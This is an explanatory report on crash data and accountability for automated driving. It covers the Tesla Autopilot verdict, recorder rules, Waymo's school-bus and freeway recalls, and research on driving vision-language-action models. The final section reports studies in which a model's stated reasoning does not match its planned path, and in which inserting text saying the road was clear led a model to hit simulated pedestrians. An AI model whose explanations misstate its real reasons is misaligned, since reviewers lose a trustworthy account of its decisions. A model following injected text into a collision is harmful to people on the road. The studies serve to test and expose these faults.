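In the Key Largo crash, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which is a driver-assistance system and does not make the car driverless. On 25 April 2019, he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that the car went through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the Tahoe.

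McGee admitted that he had been distracted, and Tesla blamed him entirely. This did not explain what Autopilot had detected, and Tesla maintained that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers then turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had recovered data from wrecked Teslas before. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes a *Washington Post* account of how greentheonly opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and found the key data within minutes. Using a copy was sensible because switching on the original computer could have overwritten files it had marked as deleted.

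The recovered file was a "collision snapshot". Gadget Review's *Tesla's $243M Truth Bomb* reports that the car had sent it to Tesla's servers straight after the crash. If so, Tesla had once held the file that it later said it couldn't find. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data. The reports establish that the data existed, but it is harder to prove that somebody hid it on purpose.

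According to Particle.news' *Tesla Hit With $243 Million Verdict*, the snapshot showed that the system had detected a vehicle at about 170 feet (52 m) and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 m), while planning a path through the parked truck. Particle.news is an aggregator, so these distances need checking against the trial record. If they are right, the car would have covered the 52 m in 1.9 s at 62 mph (27.7 m/s). Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² takes 48 m, so the car could have stopped in time only if it had braked almost at once. After a half-second delay, it would have hit the truck at about 28 mph, less than half its original speed.

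The snapshot could not show whether a better design would have kept McGee's eyes on the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and monitored drivers more closely. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Juries do not publish their reasons, so it is unclear how much the missing data contributed to the punitive award.

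Tesla asked the judge to cancel the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law" (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Electrek, 2026, *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*). Jalopnik expected Tesla to appeal.

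### What the law requires a car to record

Legally regulated recorders save much less data than the logs in these cases. The oldest is the event data recorder (EDR), which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. US federal rules do not require manufacturers to install an EDR, but they set the minimum data it must record, including speed, braking, accelerator position, seat-belt use and the sudden change in velocity. The original rule required five seconds of data before the crash, at two samples per second. In December 2024, NHTSA increased this to 20 seconds at ten samples per second for later models.

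In Tempe, a five-second recording would have started after the radar first detected the pedestrian. It would have shown the car travelling at about 44 mph and slowing slightly, and a reader could easily have concluded that the car never detected anyone.

An EDR may also fail to save data from a collision with a pedestrian, because a person is too light to slow a car much. The Tempe car's airbag system treated a loss of 7 mph within one second as a sudden deceleration. If the car weighed 2,300 kg and the woman and bicycle together weighed 80 kg, the collision itself slowed the car by only about 1.3 mph. The seat belt tightened 1.7 s after the impact, when the system wrongly classified the car's movements as running off the road.

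UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane and speed without the driver's attention. It requires these cars to have a separate data storage system for automated driving, which records when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a serious failure. Each entry is dated and timed to the nearest second. Investigators can use these entries to establish whether the human or the software was driving, but the timestamps are too coarse to measure a delay like the one in Tempe.

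| Question | US event data recorder | UN storage system | Developer's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going, and did it brake? | Yes, for a few seconds | No | Yes |
| Was the automated system driving? | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Did it begin an emergency manoeuvre? | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| What did the sensors measure? | No | No | Yes, if the car saved it |
| What did the software detect and predict? | No | No | Yes, in a modular system |

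Even a few fields can be useful. The UN system also records when a car begins a manoeuvre to reach a safe stopping place. In the San Francisco case, regulators could have learned from a collision entry, followed two seconds later by a manoeuvre entry, that the car had tried to pull over after hitting someone, but not why.

Other governments have added their own requirements. The European Union has required an EDR in all new cars since July 2024, and its separate rules for approving fully automated vehicles also cover data storage. China has a mandatory standard for recording automated driving, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to require companies to collect and share data, but leaves the details to later regulations.

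### Crash reports and access to data

US companies also have to report a crash to NHTSA if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash caused injury or sufficient damage. When Cruise filed its reports, the first was due within a day, but since June 2025 companies have had five days to report the more serious crashes. The reports contain standard fields and a written description but not the log, so readers depend on the company to mention everything important, which Cruise twice failed to do.

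State rules can also have gaps. California had a form with space to describe a driverless car's crash, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars operating under a testing permit. Its car had a deployment permit, so Cruise did not file the form.

Under a US law of 2015, the data in an EDR belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. The law protects private motorists but does little for a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, because the owner is usually the company under investigation. EU rules require EDR data to be anonymous and limit its use mainly to accident research by national authorities. The British act creates inspectors who can demand information about crashes and whose purpose is to reduce risk, not to assign blame.

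In the United States, the NTSB has a similar role, and NHTSA can demand records when it suspects a defect, as it did over Waymo cars passing school buses. US law bars the NTSB's accident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people who sue have to obtain the data themselves. The Key Largo case shows how difficult that can be. Insurance Journal describes advice to lawyers on preserving evidence early when a driver blames the car's automated features.

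Even investigators with legal powers need the developer's help to read a full log. In Tempe, Uber supplied the data and played it back for the NTSB. Exponent viewed the San Francisco crash with Cruise's own display program. The NTSB had one independent check on Uber's data, which agreed with the 8 to 15 seconds of the car's movements recorded by Volvo's factory-installed modules. The object list was the most important part of the log, but there was no second recording of it, so investigators had to trust Uber's copy.

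## Fleet monitoring, recalls and failed fixes

Most unexpected behaviour ends without a crash, so no accident investigator asks for the log. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, without hitting anyone. Events like these lead to a repair only if the company's monitoring finds them or someone outside the company films them and complains.

### From a field event to a recall

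Reports of odd behaviour reach a company by many routes. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses, NHTSA lists consumer complaints, field reports, damage claims, lawsuits and police citations, and asks how Waymo first learned of each incident.

Waymo's recall filings mention two internal bodies that act on such reports. The Field Safety Committee reviews events soon after they happen and can restrict where the cars drive or order an urgent software change. The Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall, the formal correction of a safety defect, which the manufacturer must report to NHTSA. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it has no other owners to notify. It can also finish the repair before filing the recall, so the date of a recall may not be the date of the fix.

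Three NHTSA filings show how much the pace varies: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction zones. Waymo supplied the content of all three.

| Recall | First event listed | First response | Decision to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | New software from 5 November | 2 December |
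| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Driving restrictions the same day | 24 April |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | Driving restrictions, after reviews that began on 20 April | 8 June |

In the flood case, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. This single event led to a recall, probably because the log left little doubt that the car's perception system had detected the hazard and the car still didn't stop. In response, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high.

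A single event is harder to interpret when the cars usually behave correctly. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally passes one in 10,000, an average of 0.3 a week. About 26% of weeks would then contain at least one illegal pass, so a single one would not be unusual. Three or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of weeks, and would be a good reason to look for a recent change in the software.

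### Cars that stopped for a school bus and drove on

Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A car in the way of a bus that needs to move should clear the road. According to the school-bus filing, these features had been in the software for some time without causing the problem.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet appears to have received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The Waymo then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

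The first known event was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo found the event through field monitoring, but only later recognised it as the first of a series. In October, its engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which cars were passing school buses and identified the fault. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, a software change outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall later covered 3,067 vehicles. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November.

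On 22 September, the day of the first known event, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car that had stopped at a side street beside a school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. In its filing, Waymo doesn't say when its monitoring found the 22 September event or whether this was the Atlanta event, so it is unclear whether engineers or the public noticed the problem first.

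The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but not to stop driving at those times, because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

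According to School Bus Fleet, the district complained that five of the passes came after a reassuring letter from Waymo dated 5 November. The rollout of the hotfix had only just begun, so these passes aren't clear evidence that it didn't work. To judge the hotfix, a reviewer would need to know which software version each car was running at the time.

According to the filing, the remedy changed the software's priorities so that it no longer puts clearing the way for other vehicles above waiting for a school bus with active signals. The filing does not mention reversing the change to prediction, so the software may still have calculated that the car was in a bus's way but stopped acting on it. The new priority also helps only if the software detects that the bus's signals are active.

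### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to the car's prompt about active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the surrounding events.

The bus had stopped on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus from behind, and a fourth passed it in the lane beside the Waymo car. The agent replied only after these four cars had passed. The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. All six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and five of them had human drivers.

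From the bus, this would have looked almost the same as the sequence in the recall, in which a Waymo car stops, waits and leaves too early. But the messages between the car and the agent point to a different cause.

| | Fault in the recall | Austin, 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a bystander sees | The car slows or stops, then passes the bus too early | The same |
| Apparent reason for moving | The software calculates that the car is blocking a priority vehicle | A remote agent answers that the signals are not active |
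| Where a reviewer finds it | Predictions and planning data | Remote-assistance messages |
| Would the new priority prevent it? | Yes, if the software recognises the signals | Probably not, if the software accepts the answer |

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and the agent's mistake needs a separate explanation. A strobe light is dark for part of each cycle, so a still image can show it unlit. An agent who saw other cars driving past the bus might also have assumed this was allowed. Neither possibility explains the mistake given that two stop arms were extended, unless the arms were hard to see on the agent's screen.

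Engineers could test the agent's role by rerunning the log with the answer changed to "Yes", and then with no answer. If the car stays where it is in both runs, the wrong answer caused it to move. If it drives on after a "Yes", the software has another fault, possibly the one Waymo believed it had repaired.

### Turning a log into a regression test

A regression test checks that software still handles a situation correctly after someone changes the code. Suppose a log shows a car that stops for a school bus, waits 8 seconds and drives on, 17 seconds before the bus retracts its stop arm. Engineers could turn this log into a test as follows.

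1. They cut the log so that it starts several seconds before the car goes wrong, which gives the software time to detect and track the bus.
2. They run the old software and confirm that it drives on. If it doesn't, the test can't tell a working fix from a useless one.
3. They define a pass by what the car should do: its speed stays at zero until the arm is in and the lights are off. They can't ask for a match with the recorded path, because the recorded path is the mistake.
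4. They run the new software, several times if results vary between runs.
5. They add the test to the collection that every later release has to pass.

Replay becomes difficult when the fix works, because the car now stays stopped where the recorded car drove away after 8 seconds. If the recorded car accelerated at 1.5 m/s², it was 12 m further on after another 4 seconds, so the rest of the log shows the scene from the wrong place. A stationary car's view changes slowly, so engineers can extend the last images recorded before it moved. But they have to simulate the children crossing and the arm folding in, which are the most important part of the test.

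Each test also needs a counterpart in which the car should move. Otherwise, software that never drove off after stopping for a school bus would pass every test of this kind, even though it would leave the car blocking the street after the bus had gone.

The August release shows why engineers have to test the whole system. The rule about priority vehicles hadn't changed, but the predictions it received had. If engineers had only compared the predictions with what road users did next, the new method could have scored better than the old one. A closed-loop test that required the car to wait until a school bus finished its stop would have been much more likely to expose the fault. The filing doesn't describe the tests Waymo ran before that release, and for the hotfix it mentions only "successful validation".

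### What a passed test leaves open

A passed test shows only that the software handled one recorded event, or a simulated extension of it. The next bus the car meets may be further away, partly hidden by a lorry, or fitted with lights that flash in a different pattern.

If the new software still fails at one stopped bus in 20, the probability that it passes a test on 20 independent events is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. In practice, the risk of a misleading result is higher because, as with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the engineers designed the fix using some of the same events. They can reduce this risk by setting aside some of the logs for the final check only.

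More runs of the same kind wouldn't reveal a different cause. A thousand tests built from cases where a car calculated that it was blocking a bus would include no wrong answers from remote agents, so the software could pass them all and still repeat what it did in Austin. Engineers can widen the tests by changing one thing at a time, such as hiding the stop arm, dimming the lights or reversing the agent's answer, but they have to think of each change first.

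Field data can include the effects of causes that nobody thought of. Waymo installed the hotfix in stages, so for up to 12 days some of its cars had the new software while others had the old. Comparing the two groups over those days would be better than comparing October with December, since both groups drove under the same school timetable and weather. But with only a few illegal passes a week, a 12-day comparison could detect only a large difference.

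### What NHTSA asked Waymo to produce

In its letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked for much more detail than a standard crash report contains. It defined the behaviour broadly, as passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload children, is loading or unloading them, or is just finishing, or passing one at any time while its stop arm is out. A case with a different cause, like the one in Austin, would still fit this definition.

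For each incident that wasn't a reportable crash, the agency wanted:

- all video recorded by or of the Waymo car, from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it
- video of any remote assistance
- a composite video in which the car's planned paths, the predicted paths of other road users, and everyone's speed run in time with the camera images
- a brief explanation of the decisions that led to the violation, with further views of perception or planning if the video doesn't make them clear.

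The composite video is well suited to checking Waymo's explanation of the defect. It would support that explanation if the software predicted that the bus was about to move and the car's planned path then grew longer while the stop arm was still out. If the planned path never ended short of the bus, the car never planned to stop, and the fault was a different one.

But Waymo makes the composite, which could include results calculated after the drive. The video requests don't include a log that NHTSA could rerun. The agency did ask for the software version in each incident and for Waymo's tests and analyses, including drafts. These would help it check the explanations.

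Perhaps the most useful item is how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, because nobody can calculate a violation rate without it. According to CBT News' *waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in texas*, Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to respond and could have faced fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it didn't. The letter's count of complaints and citations ended on 3 December, so it did not include the new event in Austin.

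### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, writes that the cause given in the recall "simply does not match up with the videos". In many of them, the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. In those where it stops and starts again, it generally doesn't move somewhere less in the way. A bus with its door open isn't about to drive off, so the car has no reason to make room for it.

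The last point supports Waymo's account as much as it undermines it, since a wrong prediction about the bus is the fault the company described. The cars that never slowed are harder to explain. The filing covers cars that were "stopped or stopping", and a car that passes at a steady speed seems to be neither. Either the cars slowed slightly and the videos don't show it, or there was at least one more fault. Waymo's November release also improved other behaviour around school buses, which would make sense if the company had found several problems.

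Koopman also argues that repeated failures discredit Waymo's validation as a whole. He counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but according to the filing, the recall's remedy was the November update. This hardly weakens his argument, because Waymo said it had tested and fixed this behaviour, yet its cars continued to pass school buses.

Koopman is less convincing when he compares Waymo with human drivers. By January, Austin had recorded 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 for every 100 cars, while he puts the figure for human drivers at roughly 1%. A robotaxi may spend many more hours on the road than a private car and therefore meet more school buses. If it met ten times as many, most of the difference would disappear. His point about learning from mistakes is stronger. An Austin police official reported that about 98% of drivers cited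 for passing a school bus in the first semester weren't cited again. A company that can correct every car at once should be able to match that.

Koopman proposes treating stopped school buses as outside the conditions the system can handle, and keeping the cars away from them until Waymo has proved that a fix works. Waymo did something similar with flooded roads and freeways. School buses are harder to avoid because they use ordinary streets all over a city, but Koopman points out that districts publish their stops and times.

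Waymo doesn't appear to have answered Koopman directly. He quotes its reply to an Austin television station that it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update" and was working with the district to record different patterns of bus lights. Waymo also said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure is relevant to overall risk, but not to whether the cars obey a stop arm. On 23 January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in Education Week, 2026). This gives a rough idea of how often the cars encounter school buses, though "safely" could include an illegal pass in which nobody was hurt.

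### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the recall repaired the defect and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The total is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's phrase "a large number of reported incidents" and Waymo's reply that it had "received no citations since March".

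Both statements could be true of a fix that partly worked. The period before the fix lasted about nine weeks, from the wide release of the faulty software to the end of the rollout. The period after it could include up to 36 school weeks. The table uses invented counts and assumes 3,000 stopped buses a week throughout.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses encountered | 27,000 | 108,000 |
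| Illegal passes because the car calculated that it was blocking a vehicle | 8 | 0 |
| Illegal passes for other reasons | 4 | 24 |
| All illegal passes per 10,000 buses | 4.4 | 2.2 |

In this example, two-thirds of the illegal passes happen after the fix, although the rate has halved. The fix has removed the fault it targeted, but the other faults have not improved. Their rate rises from 1.5 to 2.2 per 10,000, which could easily be chance with so few events. Waymo could fairly say that performance had improved even if NHTSA fairly said that cars were still passing school buses.

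To find out whether the real figures look like this, reviewers would need to use the logs to sort every later incident by cause. If some cars drove on because they calculated that they were blocking the bus, the hotfix did not correct the fault it was meant to correct. If none did, the recall was too narrow. Reports may also have become more complete as the case attracted attention, which would make the fix look worse than it was.

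The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but it does not rule out continuing illegal passes. If the cars encounter 3,000 stopped buses a week, they would have had 60,000 encounters in the about 20 school weeks between March and early November. By the rule of three, no citations in 60,000 encounters would put the rate of cited passes below 1 in 20,000. But a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer records the pass and somebody follows it up. If one illegal pass in ten led to a citation, the upper limit for all illegal passes would be 1 in 2,000, or one or two a week.

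Waymo can search its logs for every stopped school bus and check whether the car waited, so it doesn't have to rely on traffic citations. Publishing how often the car failed to wait, along with the number of stopped buses and the search method, would answer much of the criticism.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars also returned to a behaviour on freeways after a recall. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and how the cars responded to them.

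On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later.

The 13 entries had at least two causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo didn't report in its filing how many of the seven cars had each problem. A planned closure can go into the map before any car arrives, but that wouldn't help a car that recognises a line of cones and still drives through it to avoid something else.

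The remedy addressed both causes. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it handled planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a construction zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and resuming freeway service on 25 June.

The fix may have looked successful for about 14 weeks. Eight incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to the new recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt.

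The quiet period is weaker evidence than it seems, because the entries come in clusters. All 13 in the spring happened on three days. If the software misreads a closure, every car that reaches it may make the same mistake, so reviewers should count closures as well as cars. A fleet could drive for months without reaching another closure of the kind its software misreads.

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), it cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" after the cars repeatedly entered construction zones. Three of these entries were on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates them to 5 November, so they may not be the three that Rivers places on 9 November.

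The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 while they were holding back traffic. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If there was no construction on that stretch, the improvement would not have applied.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, for the second time in 2026. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. Recall 26E086, on closed freeway lanes, covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of its system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. The other recall concerns police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes,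 Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the software update for that recall on 6 November.

The freeway recall had no final remedy by the end of November, and the California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents them from entering more closures, but it also stops driverless cars from recording new ones. Engineers will therefore have to test the next fix on old logs, in simulation, and on drives with a person behind the wheel. By the rule of three, if the fix handled 300 different closures without a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about ten entries per 1,000 closures.

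## Explanations given by the driving system, and public trust

NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each school-bus violation. Engineers normally have to work out such explanations from the log, but some newer driving models generate their own, in a sentence or two of text alongside the planned path. A reviewer could save a lot of time by starting from that text, provided it gives the real reason for the decision.

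### Models that output a reason and a path

Vision-language-action (VLA) models for driving are language models that engineers have extended to process camera images and plan how the car drives. A typical one takes in images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It generates a reasoning text, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and a path for the car to follow.

Waymo's research model EMMA is an early example. *Introducing EMMA* (2024) lists verifying intermediate decision steps among the model's unsolved problems, along with its lack of lidar and radar. Waymo's current model combines a fast encoder for camera, lidar and radar data with a slower "Driving VLM" for situations that need more interpretation. A diagram in Waymo's slides includes "rationales" among the model's internal data, but it doesn't show how much the path depends on them. Lidar detected the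 pedestrian behind the bus, so the detection presumably came through the fast encoder, and a rationale from the slower part might not have included the pedestrian.

LINGO-1, a model from the British company Wayve, could describe a driving scene and answer questions about it, according to the company's *Robot car talk*. LINGO-1 didn't drive, so its answers were closer to an informed observer's than to a driver's. Wood (2024) reports in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* that LINGO-2, which followed in April 2024, combines vision, language and driving in one model.

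The chip company NVIDIA makes its Alpamayo models publicly available, so most of the independent tests involve them. The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, compared with 10 billion in earlier versions. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, its weights were released on 4 August 2026. The model outputs a path, a "chain of causation" that links the decision to its causes, and a label for the manoeuvre, such as "yield". NVIDIA promises decisions that developers can "inspect, validate and trust".

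NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) also recommends using the large model as a teacher for smaller ones that can run in a car. If engineers then use the large model to explain a recorded drive, its text is a separate interpretation of the drive, because the smaller model in the car chose the path.

Even when one model produces both the explanation and the driving path, the path may not depend on the explanation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes one such model, Alpamayo, in which a language model processes the images, motion history and prompt, and generates the reasoning text. A second network then starts with random noise and refines it into a path. At every layer, this network can use the language model's internal values for the images and motion history as well as for the text. In basic training, engineers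 compare the text with a reference text and the path with a recorded path, so a model can do well on both comparisons even if its path doesn't depend on its text.

### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it states what caused the action. Suppose a car slows near a crosswalk and the explanation mentions a pedestrian there. If the network slowed the car only because the vehicle ahead slowed, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

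Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from useful reasoning. Generating reasoning text may improve a model's driving even if the text misdescribes how the model chose its path, so better driving is not evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

The same problem affects images that highlight the regions a network supposedly relied on. *Lost in Fog* (2026) describes such images as approximations of a model's reasoning. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested the highlighted regions by masking them and kept only those that affected the network's output.

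Researchers test reasoning texts with the same but-for test that engineers apply to lidar points. They either change the text and keep the images, or remove the object the text names and run the model again.

### Changing the stated reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing each model's reasoning text before the model generated a path. They deleted the text, changed the decision in it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), or replaced the decision with its negation. As a control, they paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit. They also blanked the cameras for comparison.

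The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the original and altered paths. The figures for ORION come from 799 scenes in one dataset, and those for the other models come from 349 events in another.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
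| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path moves more when the text is missing than when its meaning changes, so the model depends on having some text but makes little use of its content. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern, as expected if the meaning mattered.

Manalu and colleagues still consider the connection weak, because the largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since no model can drive sensibly without images. Rewriting the decision also moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 m more than paraphrasing it did. If that extra shift were sideways, it would be more than half the width of a 3.5 m lane.

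In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in the CARLA simulator. They had Alpamayo-1.5 drive along an empty road and repeatedly replaced its reasoning with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20.1 m less than in normal runs (95% confidence interval 17.1 m to 23.0 m, seven runs). As a control, they reinserted the model's own text, which had no effect on its predicted paths.

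Inserting a text that had originally accompanied braking shortened ORION's planned distance by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. The text influenced ORION's path, but apparently not through its meaning.

Yet ORION's explanations generally matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did. ORION's text and path both depended on the same scene, so they could agree without one causing the other. A reviewer who checked only whether the stated reason fitted the manoeuvre would trust ORION more, even though its explanations were less faithful.

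Faithfulness also carries a risk, because if a model really follows its text, an error in the text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road, and Alpamayo-1.5 stopped for all of them when it used its own reasoning. When they inserted text saying that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a stationary car blocking the lane.

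Alpamayo learned from real footage, so simulated images probably weaken the influence of its cameras. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper bounds. In one scene from *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), replacing Alpamayo-1.5's text did not change its path at all. One scene can't outweigh the other two studies, but it suggests that the text's influence varies between scenes.

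Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models 7,285 questions about cause and effect, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The models that answered best did not plan noticeably more accurate paths (correlation about −0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The questions also test whether a model understands a scene, not whether it reports its own reasons correctly.

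Both of the larger studies found that the text's meaning had more influence in Alpamayo-1.5 than in Alpamayo-R1. NVIDIA trained the later model further to make its text and path agree, which may explain the difference. Neither study included Alpamayo 2 Super.

### Removing the object the text names

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as its reason, using software that removes shadows and reflections as well. They discarded cases where a trace remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 425 objects across three models.

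When the team erased an object from the images and reran the models, none of the new texts named that object as a reason, so the texts do depend on the images. The paths did not always follow the new texts. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its text described nudging left for another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

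*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment showing the opposite failure, in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's path, sometimes enough to cause a collision, but left its explanation unchanged. A reviewer reading the log would find a sensible explanation recorded with a dangerous path.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited paths went in the stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, which is close to chance. The test may understate how often Alpamayo's paths matched its texts, because the team judged direction by which side the path ended on, and many of those texts describe small movements within a lane. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m, the road curves 50² / (2 × 500) = 2.5 m to the right over 50 m, so a car that moves half a metre to the left within its lane still ends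 up 2 m to the right of its original heading.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A model can also choose the right action for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to brake by imitating recordings of human drivers, and its camera images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most of the braking from that light without learning anything about pedestrians. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network may never start braking.

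Open-loop replay would not reveal the fault, because the recorded images already contain the light and the network would therefore brake at almost all the right moments. To expose the fault, engineers would have to cover the light in the images, or run the network in a closed loop so that the light depended on the network's decisions.

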